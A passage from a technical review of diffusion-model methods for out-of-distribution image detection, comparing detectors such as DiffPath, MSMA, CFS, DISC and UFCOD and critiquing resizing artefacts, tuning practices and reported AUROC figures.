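Matched resizing also overturns the early evidence for path curvature. In the preprint, DiffPath-1D, which uses only path curvature, has an AUROC of 0.998 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA. In the published version it has 0.394, which is worse than chance. The figures for CIFAR-10 and SVHN are the same in both versions, so resizing is probably the main change. DiffPath-1D's average over the 12 pairs falls from 0.936 to 0.806.

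### Matched resizing does not remove every trace

The remedy equalises the blur from enlarging images, but it can't undo the effects of shrinking them. A network that takes 32 × 32 pixel images never needs enlarged inputs, so the CelebA and Textures photographs are shrunk to that size, while CIFAR-10's files are used as they are. CIFAR-10's creators also shrank their photographs, but not necessarily by the same method.

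MSMA's results fit this concern. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, Heng and colleagues measured high AUROCs against two datasets whose images had to be shrunk, CelebA (1.000) and Textures (0.986). The AUROCs were lower against the two whose images were already the right size, SVHN (0.957) and CIFAR-100 (0.615). The datasets differ in many other ways too, so this pattern is only suggestive.

It does cast doubt on the nearly perfect results that Mahmood and colleagues reported for MSMA on resized TinyImageNet and LSUN. TinyImageNet, much like CIFAR-100, shows everyday objects and animals. If MSMA reaches only 0.615 on CIFAR-100, new content alone is unlikely to explain its result of 0.999 or above on TinyImageNet.

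Heng and colleagues also ran DiffPath on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that treats CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10. DiffPath-6D's average AUROC over the two was 0.607. If its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.580, as in their main experiments with the same model, its AUROC on TinyImageNet must have been about 0.63. DiffPath and MSMA are different detectors, but this result suggests that TinyImageNet isn't an easy OOD set. Resizing traces therefore probably account for much of MSMA's success there. Running MSMA on copies of both sets processed the same way would test this directly.

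### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images have the same size and general style, so using this pair largely removes the resizing problem but makes detection much harder. The first seven AUROCs below come from Heng and colleagues, and the SCOPED figures come from Barkley and colleagues.

| Detector | Network trained on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood bound | CIFAR-10 | 0.521 |
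| DDPM-OOD (restoration error) | CIFAR-10 | 0.536 |
| MSMA | CIFAR-10 | 0.615 |
| DiffPath-1D | ImageNet | 0.551 |
| DiffPath-6D | ImageNet | 0.580 |
| DiffPath-6D | CelebA | 0.590 |
| DiffPath-6D | Nothing (random weights) | 0.538 |
| SCOPED | CelebA | 0.477 |
| SCOPED without the sign factor | CelebA | 0.863 |

Even MSMA's AUROC of 0.615 would have little practical use. If the novelty scores for both sets followed normal curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of CIFAR-10 images would catch only 11% of CIFAR-100 images. With an AUROC of 0.9, it would catch 57%.

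The result for random weights is a useful baseline. An untrained network can't recognise new categories, but its outputs still depend on brightness, contrast and other simple properties of the input. With 10,000 test images from each set, chance variation would move an AUROC by only about 0.004, so 0.538 would indicate a small low-level difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The trained detectors may be partly detecting the same difference.

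SCOPED's 0.863 without the sign factor is an outlier. Its network was trained only on faces, and the best single timestep for this pair in the standard method was one where the image is almost clean. Detecting new kinds of animals and objects under these conditions would be surprising, so a difference in fine detail or an accident of the density fit seems at least as likely an explanation.

EigenScore may do better than most of these detectors. The averages that Shoushtari and colleagues report imply an AUROC a little under 0.8 for tuned EigenScore over the two orders of this pair, compared with about 0.55 for DDPM-OOD. But as with the far-OOD pairs, they tuned the timesteps for each pair on OOD images, so this advantage may also depend on information that a user wouldn't have.

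Rouzoumka and colleagues considered SCOPED and EigenScore for their comparison but included neither. They could not obtain a suitable rerun of SCOPED. EigenScore took much more compute to run, and some of its public files did not work reliably. The high figures for both methods therefore still need independent confirmation.

Generative models don't always fail on this pair. Heng and colleagues quote AUROCs of 0.830 for an energy-based model, a network that assigns each image an unnormalised log-density, and 0.736 for an older model whose likelihood was corrected for compressed file size. These figures come from other papers with their own settings, so they show only that better results may be possible without labels.

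Holding out one category of CIFAR-10 tests content even more cleanly, because all the images come from the same collection. When Livernoche and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on raw pixels, both their noise-estimating network and nearest neighbours performed close to chance.

### A mixed result on OpenOOD

OpenOOD also has a near-OOD task with TinyImageNet as the ID set. The OOD images come from SSB-hard, which contains categories chosen for their resemblance to ImageNet's, and NINCO, whose creators checked that its photographs show none of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Heng and colleagues compared DiffPath-6D with four methods that read the outputs or features of a trained image classifier. The figures are average AUROCs over the OOD sets in each task:

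| Method | CIFAR-10 as ID set | TinyImageNet as ID set |
|---|---|---|
| KLM (class probabilities) | 0.792 | 0.808 |
| ViM (features and class scores) | 0.887 | 0.787 |
| Nearest neighbours on features | 0.907 | 0.816 |
| DICE (simplified class scores) | 0.783 | 0.818 |
| DiffPath-6D, ImageNet model | 0.607 | 0.845 |

DiffPath comes last on CIFAR-10 and first on TinyImageNet. Heng and colleagues suggest that classifiers suit near-OOD tasks better because they must learn the fine distinctions between categories. A generative model learns the overall distribution of images, and the distributions of similar datasets can overlap heavily. They also point out that classifiers, unlike diffusion models, need labelled ID images.

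This explains the result on CIFAR-10 but not the one on TinyImageNet. One difference is that TinyImageNet's categories come from ImageNet, the dataset used to train the diffusion model. DiffPath may therefore benefit from a network trained on images similar to the ID set. Differences in cropping, compression or resizing between the collections could also help it. Testing whether DiffPath detects the new categories would require OOD images from the same source as the ID images, processed identically.

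### DISC: which statistic responds to which change?

Most detectors reduce an image to one novelty score, so they give the same kind of alarm for a damaged photograph and an unfamiliar animal. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to tell such cases apart. Their method, DISC, adds noise to an image at several levels, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and compares the two versions in several ways:

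| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Differences between individual pixels |
| SSIM | Changes in local brightness, contrast and structure |
| LPIPS | Distance between features in a pretrained vision network |
| Local complexity | How stable the diffusion network's features are under small changes |
| Local binary patterns | Texture, recorded by comparing each pixel with its neighbours |
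| Wavelets | Strength of detail at different scales and orientations |

DISC keeps every result at every noise level, with 20 levels for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, instead of adding them up.

The mean squared error is closely related to earlier statistics. Write the denoised image as $D=x_t-\sigma\varepsilon_\theta$, with the image at full strength. Then

$$x_t-D=\sigma\varepsilon_\theta, \qquad x_0-D=\sigma(\varepsilon_\theta-\varepsilon).$$

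Comparing $D$ with the noisy image therefore measures the score norm, while comparing it with the clean image measures the denoising error. Jaziri and colleagues' main formula uses the noisy image, but their implementation notes describe a comparison with the clean one. They also use a multi-step sampler, so their reconstructions may differ from the single-step $D$.

For ordinary OOD detection, they fit an isolation forest to the ID vectors. This method splits the data at random and flags inputs that end up alone after only a few splits. With ImageNet as the ID set, the combined statistics and four of their components have these AUROCs:

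| OOD set | Squared error | Binary patterns | LPIPS | SSIM | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O: new categories | 0.611 | 0.601 | 0.627 | 0.588 | 0.658 |
| ImageNet-A: familiar categories, hard photographs | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.626 | 0.577 | 0.607 |
| ImageNet-C: corrupted photographs | 0.530 | 0.555 | 0.606 | 0.559 | 0.557 |
| Mirrored photographs | 0.505 | 0.494 | 0.506 | 0.504 | 0.507 |
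| Partly blacked-out photographs | 0.482 | 0.898 | 0.685 | 0.849 | 0.767 |
| Museum butterflies | 0.983 | 0.638 | 0.705 | 0.826 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.558 | 0.956 | 0.837 | 0.498 | 0.801 |
| MNIST digits | 0.989 | 0.995 | 0.474 | 0.650 | 0.989 |

ImageNet-O is the closest of these to a test of new content alone, since it contains ordinary photographs of categories outside ImageNet's 1,000. No single statistic in the table has an AUROC above 0.627, and combining them raises it only to 0.658. A detector based on a classifier's features reaches 0.690.

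The highest figures mostly come with obvious changes in appearance. The squared error reaches 0.983 on butterflies, and the plain backgrounds of the museum photographs are a more likely reason than the subject, since ImageNet already includes several kinds of butterfly. On CIFAR-10, binary patterns, the texture statistic, reach 0.956, while the squared error is close to chance. The ImageNet experiments use 64 × 64 pixels, so CIFAR-10 images have to be enlarged, and Jaziri and colleagues describe no matched resizing. The binary patterns may well be detecting the same blur that inflated DiffPath's results.

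But these statistics don't respond to every low-level change. All of them do poorly on ImageNet-C, whose images have faults such as noise and blur, although the experiment didn't use a fixed severity. Chance performance on mirrored photographs isn't a failure, because a mirrored photograph is usually just as plausible as the original.

Combining the statistics can also make detection worse. Binary patterns alone detect partly blacked-out images better than DISC (0.898 versus 0.767). An isolation forest picks at random which numbers to split on, so it can miss strong evidence in one of them when the others look normal. The best choice of statistics depends on the OOD set, which the user doesn't know in advance.

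### Recognising the type of change

To test whether DISC can identify the kind of OOD input, Jaziri and colleagues sort OOD images into five groups for each dataset. For ImageNet, the groups are ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O, ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they are butterflies, MNIST, mirrored images, partly blacked-out images and images with adversarial noise, which is designed to fool a classifier. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time if the groups were equally large.

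In one test, a clustering algorithm divides the images into five clusters without using labels, and the researchers then match the clusters to the groups. In the other, a small network learns from labelled examples of each group.

| Input to the classifier | CIFAR-10, clustering | CIFAR-10, labelled | ImageNet, clustering | ImageNet, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared errors only | 39.7% | 38.2% | 32.8% | 39.1% |
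| Ten other detectors together | 49.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% | 33.7% |
| DISC | 51.2% | 71.3% | 47.8% | 62.0% |

On ImageNet, DISC is clearly better at identifying the group. On CIFAR-10 with labels, its lead over the combined outputs of ten ordinary detectors is smaller than the variation between runs. A trained classifier can recognise only the five groups it has seen, so it would have to assign a new kind of change to one of them.

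A group does not exactly match a type of change. ImageNet-O and CIFAR-10 differ in image size and processing as well as content. A network that separates them could be recognising the dataset, which would be less useful for deciding whether an image is damaged or shows something new.

In the ablations, using several kinds of comparison seems to matter more than using many noise levels. On ImageNet with labels, squared error alone, used at all noise levels, gives 39.1% accuracy. All the comparisons at the best single level give 56.8%, and using all levels raises this only to 60.6%. Jaziri and colleagues put the loss from using a single level at 3.8 to 8.5 percentage points, but the differences in their table are 3.8 points with labels and 1.6 with clustering.

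They also prove that any detector based on one number must miss some changes in the distribution of images. If some images that share a value of the statistic become more common and others less common, while their total probability stays the same, the distribution of images changes but the distribution of the statistic doesn't. DiffPath-1D's failure to distinguish photographs from their negatives is a practical example.

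The proof applies to any summary that gives different images the same value, whether it is a single number or a long vector like DISC's. Adding more numbers can reduce the range of undetectable changes but can't eliminate it. The theorem also doesn't show that the changes DISC detects are the ones that matter to users.

### Reading the network's internal features

A diffusion network produces its noise prediction in the last stage of its computation. Rouzoumka and colleagues ask whether earlier stages contain information that score norms lose. Their method, Canonical Feature Snapshots (CFS), adds a little noise to an image, runs the network once, and records the activations, or internal values, of two blocks. One is deep in the encoder, the half of the network that compresses the image, and the other is late in the decoder, which builds up the noise prediction.

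Each block produces many feature maps, which are grids of values showing how strongly the network responds at each position. CFS keeps the mean and standard deviation of each map. This gives a list of $D$ numbers $z_j$ for each block. If $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ are the mean and variance of $z_j$ over ID images, the block's novelty score is

$$\frac1D\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{(z_j-\mu_j)^2}{v_j}.$$

The final novelty score is the average over the two blocks. A simpler version uses only the decoder.

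In Rouzoumka and colleagues' comparison, every method uses the same networks, preprocessing, test images and matched noise levels. The two network designs are improved-diffusion and EDM, each with a version trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CelebA. These are the average AUROCs over the same 12 pairs of datasets that Heng and colleagues used:

| Detector | Evaluations | CIFAR-10, improved | CIFAR-10, EDM | CelebA, improved | CelebA, EDM |
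|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSMA | 10 | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.881 | 0.790 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.778 | 0.792 | 0.829 | 0.776 |
| GEPC | 8 | 0.616 | 0.774 | 0.749 | 0.745 |
| DDPM-OOD | 364 | 0.550 | 0.559 | 0.581 | 0.575 |
| CFS, decoder only | 1 | 0.886 | 0.919 | 0.907 | 0.914 |
| CFS, both blocks | 1 | 0.887 | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.928 |

CFS with both blocks beats MSMA in all four settings, by 0.027 to 0.138 AUROC, and needs one evaluation instead of ten. With only two evaluations, MSMA's average on the CIFAR-10 networks is still 0.781 for improved-diffusion and 0.770 for EDM, so its other eight noise levels add little. CFS gets worse with more levels. On the improved-diffusion network, its AUROC falls from 0.887 with one level to 0.868 with two and 0.843 with four.

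The comparison is less fair to MSMA in another way, because MSMA normally uses a separate network trained on each ID set. In that form it averaged 0.945 in Heng and colleagues' tests, higher than any CFS result in the table, although the two studies used different implementations. Score norms therefore seem to contain much useful information when the network has learned the ID set. CFS's advantage here may come mainly from working better with a network trained on other data.

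Rouzoumka and colleagues support CFS with a theorem about two Gaussian distributions that have the same covariance but different means. It shows that adding the encoder's features to the decoder's can't reduce the separation between ID and OOD images when separation is measured by a distance that accounts for correlations between features. The formula above ignores those correlations, so adding the encoder can make the actual detector slightly worse, as it does with the EDM network trained on CIFAR-10.

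They also propose a way to choose blocks without OOD images. It favours blocks whose features vary a lot between ID images but little when the same image receives different noise. Across the candidate blocks, the rank correlation between the ratio of these two variations and average AUROC was 0.862 for improved-diffusion and 0.760 for EDM. Another of their diagnostics has a correlation above 0.9, but it measures how far the average OOD features lie from the ID average, so we would expect it to predict detection.

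### Better features may still describe texture

A detector that reads internal features may still respond to texture rather than content. The mean and standard deviation of each feature map omit where features occur, so they describe an image's texture better than its arrangement of objects. The late decoder block, which is close to the pixel output, also works better on its own than the deep encoder block. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the decoder block averages 0.886 and 0.919, compared with 0.849 and 0.900 for the encoder block.

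CFS works best with little noise and falls to chance when the noise is strong, which also fits an explanation based on fine detail. Low noise preserves both objects and texture, so this result alone can't establish whether CFS detects new content or new texture. But it doesn't suggest that CFS relies on the broad shapes that survive longest as noise increases.

Eleven of the 12 pairs are also far-OOD, and seven of them combine a set of small images with one that had to be shrunk. Identical preprocessing makes the comparison between detectors fair, but all of them could still use any traces left by shrinking. CFS could average 0.916 even if it performed at chance on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, provided it averaged 0.954 on the other 11 pairs. Rouzoumka and colleagues list CIFAR-10 as a difficult ID set for their method because its images are so varied.

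Replacing the simple distance in CFS with nearest neighbours raises its average on the CIFAR-10 networks to 0.910 for improved-diffusion and 0.950 for EDM. Differences in performance between methods can therefore come partly from how they model the ID values, as Mahmood and colleagues had already found for MSMA.

Javid and colleagues' DUO is less radical. It keeps the restoration error but adds a measure of how sensitive the network's features are. DUO and CFS both treat the network's output as incomplete evidence.

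CFS's results don't yet prove that the noise prediction lacks the information MSMA misses. MSMA records one number at each of ten noise levels, while CFS can record hundreds from a single pass. A noise prediction is a full image, and its norm discards almost everything in it. A fairer test would summarise the noise prediction with as many numbers as CFS takes from the features, perhaps by measuring its strength at different scales, orientations and positions, and then compare the two summaries on OOD images that differ from the ID set only in content.

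## 2024 to 2026: can one model serve many in-distribution sets?

CFS, DiffPath and SCOPED can each use one network for several ID sets, while MSMA normally trains a new network for each set. Sharing is convenient because a detector with its own generative model needs retraining whenever the ID data change, as Heng and colleagues point out. *Geometry over Density* presents a single diffusion model as a universal feature extractor for OOD detection. The published averages don't directly show how much sharing reduces accuracy, because the set used to train the network is often also one of the test sets.

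### What the shared network replaces

The network stays fixed across ID sets, but a user with a new set still has to collect examples, run them through the network and fit a density to the resulting statistics. The network learns nothing about the ID set. It only supplies the statistics, and the fitted density models which inputs are familiar.

Reusing one model still saves a lot of work. DiffPath uses ten steps, and one A5000 graphics card takes 0.25 seconds per step to process 256 images of 32 × 32 pixels. At that speed, measuring all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes about eight minutes. By comparison, training the CelebA network in *Geometry over Density* took 800,000 iterations.

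The number of in-distribution examples a user needs depends mainly on the density fit. For DiffPath-6D, Heng and colleagues considered mixtures with up to 100 clusters. If each cluster has its own full covariance matrix, a 100-cluster mixture has 2,799 free parameters, far too many to estimate from a hundred images.

### Four base sets compared

Heng and colleagues ran DiffPath-6D on their 12 dataset pairs with networks trained on four different base sets and with an untrained network. The table splits the AUROCs by whether the pair includes CelebA. MSMA, in the last row, uses a separate network for each ID set.

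| Detector and base set | Six pairs with CelebA | Six pairs without CelebA | All 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPath, CelebA | 0.979 | 0.883 | 0.931 |
| DiffPath, CIFAR-10 | 0.818 | 0.888 | 0.853 |
| DiffPath, ImageNet | 0.844 | 0.857 | 0.850 |
| DiffPath, SVHN | 0.814 | 0.861 | 0.838 |
| DiffPath, untrained | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.501 |
| MSMA, one network per ID set | 0.971 | 0.918 | 0.945 |

The CelebA network comes within 0.014 of MSMA overall. But Heng and colleagues acknowledge that its lead over networks trained on the other base sets comes from the pairs that include CelebA. On the other six pairs, it is slightly behind the CIFAR-10 network and 0.036 behind MSMA.

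The CelebA pairs are a poor test of sharing. In four of them, CelebA is the ID set, so the network was trained on the familiar images, as MSMA's would have been. In the other two, CelebA supplies the OOD images, so the network was trained on the source it is supposed to flag. A user can't train on inputs nobody has anticipated. Training on the OOD source doesn't always help either. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the network trained on SVHN has the lowest AUROC of the four trained networks, at 0.742.

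The experiment also doesn't show that faces make a better base set than ImageNet's more varied photographs. The ImageNet network takes 64 × 64 pixel images and the others take 32 × 32, so with matched resizing the ImageNet network receives enlarged, blurry images unlike most of those it trained on. DiffPath-1D, which uses path curvature alone, averages 0.822 with the CelebA network and 0.806 with the ImageNet network, so most of the CelebA network's advantage appears only with the six-number version.

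DiffPath and MSMA differ in both statistic and network, but the same results also allow a comparison in which only the network changes. DiffPath-6D averages 0.905 when it uses the matching network for each ID set (CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA), which is lower than the 0.931 it averages when it uses the CelebA network for all three.

One pair accounts for this surprising result. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the CIFAR-10 network has an AUROC of 0.484 and the CelebA network 0.897. Over the other 11 pairs, separate networks average 0.943 and the shared one 0.934. Sharing a network therefore hurts DiffPath's performance little on these datasets. It seems to hurt MSMA more, which averaged only 0.790 to 0.881 when Rouzoumka and colleagues ran it on shared networks, although their implementation differed.

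The untrained network averages 0.501, but its results on individual pairs range from 0.310 for CIFAR-10 against Textures to 0.693 for SVHN against CIFAR-100. Training makes the statistics much more useful, but even a network with random weights responds to some low-level differences, as it did on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

### The tuning dispute

A detector for unknown inputs should not be tuned on the OOD images used to test it. Barkley and colleagues say that DiffPath breaks this rule by sweeping its settings on OOD benchmarks, whereas SCOPED, their detector based on log-density curvature, uses only ID images to set its noise levels.

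The DiffPath paper supports only part of this criticism. Heng and colleagues tried several mixture sizes and covariance types, but they don't say which data they used to choose among them. They may have chosen fairly, by fitting each mixture to some of the ID images and checking how much probability it gave to the rest.

A partial rerun in *Geometry over Density* suggests that the mixture settings matter only modestly. The rerun used a Gaussian mixture on six DiffPath-style statistics from a CelebA network and averaged 0.839 over four pairs, compared with Heng and colleagues' 0.859 on the same pairs. The gap of 0.020 could come from tuning or from other differences between the two implementations.

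The choice of base set matters more. DiffPath's average ranges from 0.838 to 0.931 across the four trained networks, and only tests with OOD images showed that CelebA was the best. Barkley and colleagues chose the CelebA network for SCOPED partly because it had done well in that earlier work, so their choice relied partly on OOD results, even though SCOPED's noise levels may come from ID images alone.

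With this network, SCOPED scores slightly lower than DiffPath and MSMA over its nine pairs. The gap is wider on the four pairs that don't include CelebA, where SCOPED averages 0.805, DiffPath 0.848 and MSMA 0.882. These gaps don't isolate the effect of tuning, because the detectors also use different statistics.

SCOPED's own results give a better idea of what an ID-only choice can cost. Barkley and colleagues tried 25 combinations of an early timestep and a middle one. The early timestep made little difference on average, but the middle one mattered:

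| Middle timestep | Average AUROC over nine pairs and five early timesteps |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.778 |
| 200 | 0.835 |
| 300 | 0.888 |
| 400 | 0.875 |
| 500 | 0.834 |

Their rule picked timestep 300, the best of the five, partly because the curve of remaining signal begins a roughly linear decline there. The rule is reasonable but leaves some room for judgement, and a slightly different one could have picked 200, which scored 0.053 lower.

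### UFCOD: detection with about 100 ID examples

UFCOD, the detector in *Geometry over Density* (2026), tries to reduce the number of ID examples as well as avoid retraining. It adds noise to an image at ten levels, asks a CelebA network for its noise prediction $\varepsilon_t$ at each, and computes the two energies introduced earlier, Path Energy and Dynamics Energy:

$$E_{\text{path}}=\sum_t\lVert\varepsilon_t\rVert^2, \qquad E_{\text{dyn}}=\sum_t\lVert\varepsilon_{t+1}-\varepsilon_t\rVert^2.$$

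The implementation notes describe using the same noise sample at all ten levels, although the main text seems to describe a new one for each. With a new sample at each level, Dynamics Energy would mostly measure differences between the noise samples, the same problem as in DOSE3.

UFCOD keeps 150 reference images when CIFAR-10 is the ID set, 100 for SVHN and 80 for CelebA. If $f$ is the pair of energies for a test image and $f_i$ the pair for the $i$-th reference image, the novelty score is

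$$-T\log\sum_i\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert f-f_i\rVert}{T}\right), \qquad T=0.5.$$

The closest reference images contribute most to the sum, so the score behaves like a smoothed distance to the nearest neighbour. The sum is also a kernel density estimate, with a pointed bump instead of a bell curve around each reference image, although the paper presents the method as geometry, in contrast to density estimation. The score equals $-T$ times the logarithm of this estimate, apart from a constant.

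UFCOD averages an AUROC of 0.937 over the 12 pairs, slightly higher than DiffPath's 0.931 with a CelebA network. Both average 0.883 on the six pairs without CelebA, so the whole gain comes from the six with CelebA, the base set. Matching DiffPath with so few reference images is still impressive. Like DiffPath, UFCOD fails to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, where its AUROC is 0.547.

UFCOD needs more data than these small reference sets suggest. It selects the reference images to represent the ID set as evenly as possible, which requires a larger pool to select from. This is a minor problem, because picking them at random lowers performance by only about 0.01 in the paper's tests. When CelebA is the ID set, however, the network has already trained on the familiar images, so the 80 reference images are a small part of what the detector has learned from.

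AUROC also doesn't measure how accurately a user can set a threshold from few examples. If a user sets the threshold so that 5 of 100 separate ID images exceed it, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. A hundred examples may be enough to detect OOD images, but setting a reliable threshold takes more.

### Problems with UFCOD's comparisons and theory

*Geometry over Density* ranks UFCOD first among the methods it compares, including those trained on complete ID sets. MSMA averages only 0.483 in the paper's main table, but it is run there with a CIFAR-10 network even when SVHN or CelebA is the ID set, which isn't how MSMA is meant to work.

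Further tables report MSMA with networks trained on SVHN and CelebA. Matching each network to its ID set should help, but MSMA then averages 0.399, compared with 0.945 in Heng and colleagues' tests. With SVHN as the ID set, its AUROCs range from 0.112 to 0.321. The rerun may have treated large score norms as signs of novelty instead of fitting a density, which could explain results so far below chance. The plain likelihood averages 0.706 with the same matching, close to Heng and colleagues' 0.689, so the problem seems specific to some of the methods. UFCOD's 0.937 is good but slightly below MSMA's 0.945 in Heng and colleagues' tests.

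The paper also reports some results inconsistently. On CIFAR-10 against Textures, the text reports an AUROC of 0.954 for UFCOD and says this beats DiffPath's 0.923, but the table lists UFCOD at 0.883.

The paper's own measurements, made with the CelebA network, also count against its claim that unfamiliar images have higher energy:

| Dataset | Path Energy, mean ± standard deviation | Dynamics Energy, mean ± standard deviation |
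|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 5.62 ± 2.31 | 2.78 ± 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.21 ± 1.82 | 2.15 ± 0.94 |
| SVHN | 3.87 ± 1.24 | 1.89 ± 0.67 |

The base set has the highest average energy of the three. The spreads are also hard to reconcile with the reported AUROC of 1.000 for CelebA against SVHN. If the values were normally distributed, either energy alone would give an AUROC of about 0.75. Combining the two could give a higher AUROC if their relationship differed between the datasets, but the ratio of their averages is almost the same in both.

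The evidence for preferring geometry over density is weak too. With all six statistics, a Gaussian mixture averages 0.839 on four pairs, nearest neighbours 0.837 and a distance that accounts for correlations 0.845. UFCOD's score reaches 0.869 but uses only the two energies, so its gain may come from dropping the other four statistics. In a separate test with CIFAR-10 and SVHN as ID sets, dropping them raised the average from 0.874 to 0.908.

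*Geometry over Density* justifies this choice with a proof that squared values give the most precise estimate of a Gaussian's variance. The proof assumes that noise predictions average zero and that OOD images change only their variance. Photographs and their negatives are a counterexample. DiffPath-6D tells them apart using sums that UFCOD drops, so UFCOD would probably fail on them, as DiffPath-1D did.

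### Errors weighted by structural similarity

*Zero-Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models* (Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's prediction errors, whereas DiffPath and UFCOD use the predictions themselves. Its detector, DiffPathV2, squares the difference between predicted and actual noise at every pixel and noise level, then multiplies each squared error by $1-\text{SSIM}$. SSIM, one of the comparisons in DISC, measures how closely the image resembles the sum of the noise predictions, so errors count more where the two look different.

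As in DiffPath-6D, the detector sums the first three powers of these values and of their changes between noise levels, then fits a Gaussian mixture to the six totals. The source of the actual noise is unclear, because the published algorithm takes both the predicted and the actual noise from DDIM inversion, which adds no random noise to compare with the prediction. Elsewhere, Abdi and colleagues describe ordinary random noising, which would provide it.

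The first three columns of AUROCs below use a CelebA network, and the last uses an ImageNet network:

| ID set against OOD set | DiffPath-6D | Errors only | Errors with SSIM | Errors with SSIM, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.910 | 0.934 | 0.949 | 0.086 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.590 | 0.527 | 0.994 | 0.001 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
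| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.911 | 0.744 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.798 | 0.689 |
| CelebA against Textures | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.802 | 1.000 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.946 | 0.760 |

Abdi and colleagues report an average of 0.949 for the full method, but their 12 printed results average 0.946, almost the same as MSMA's 0.945. Using errors instead of predictions makes no difference on average. Adding the SSIM weights greatly improves one result and makes several others worse.

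The improved result is an AUROC of 0.994 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, which would be a major advance. But with the ImageNet network, the AUROC is 0.001. The method still separates the two sets almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction, scoring nearly every CIFAR-100 image as more typical of CIFAR-10 than the CIFAR-10 test images.

The same paper reports a similar pattern for a different method, which calculates an image's likelihood from denoising errors. On this pair, that method's AUROC is 1.000 with an ImageNet network and 0.000 with a CelebA network, while the likelihood bound in the DiffPath tests scores 0.521. A difference in how the evaluation processed the two datasets could produce such results, but a simple difference in the images should also have affected the unweighted errors, which reach only 0.527. The 0.994 result is not good evidence that a shared model can recognise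 new content until someone reproduces it. Without this pair, DiffPathV2 averages 0.942 and DiffPath 0.962.

### The case for and against sharing

The best evidence for a shared model comes from medical images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* describes a five-step relative of DiffPath. With this method, a network trained on about 90,000 tissue images detected unfamiliar types of blood cell with an AUROC of 0.896. A network trained on the familiar blood cells reached 0.886, and it needed about 10,000 images to get that close. The familiar and unfamiliar cells come from the same collection, so differences in resizing probably don't explain the result. A hospital with only a few hundred images of a new kind could therefore do better with a network from a related field than with one trained on its own images.

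The main argument against sharing a model is that users have no reliable way to choose the base set. On the same blood-cell test, an ImageNet network reached an AUROC of only 0.597. A user would have needed unfamiliar cells to discover this, because AUROC can't be computed without OOD examples. A density fit always produces a normal range, even if the network's statistics are nearly useless for the task.

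Training on more varied data doesn't solve this problem. A network trained on all the colour datasets in the same medical collection scored 0.775 on the blood cells, well below the score of the network trained on tissue alone. Barkley and colleagues found that detectors trained on their most varied robot recordings were often weaker. Heng and colleagues suggest adding images from the user's field to the training data, which may help but loses some of the convenience of a ready-made network.

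The choice may depend mostly on how many ID examples a user has. With only a hundred, training a separate diffusion model is hardly realistic, and a shared network from a similar field is the obvious option. With tens of thousands, MSMA's lead of 0.036 on the pairs without CelebA is a reason to train a separate model, provided that the ID set stays the same long enough to make it worth training.
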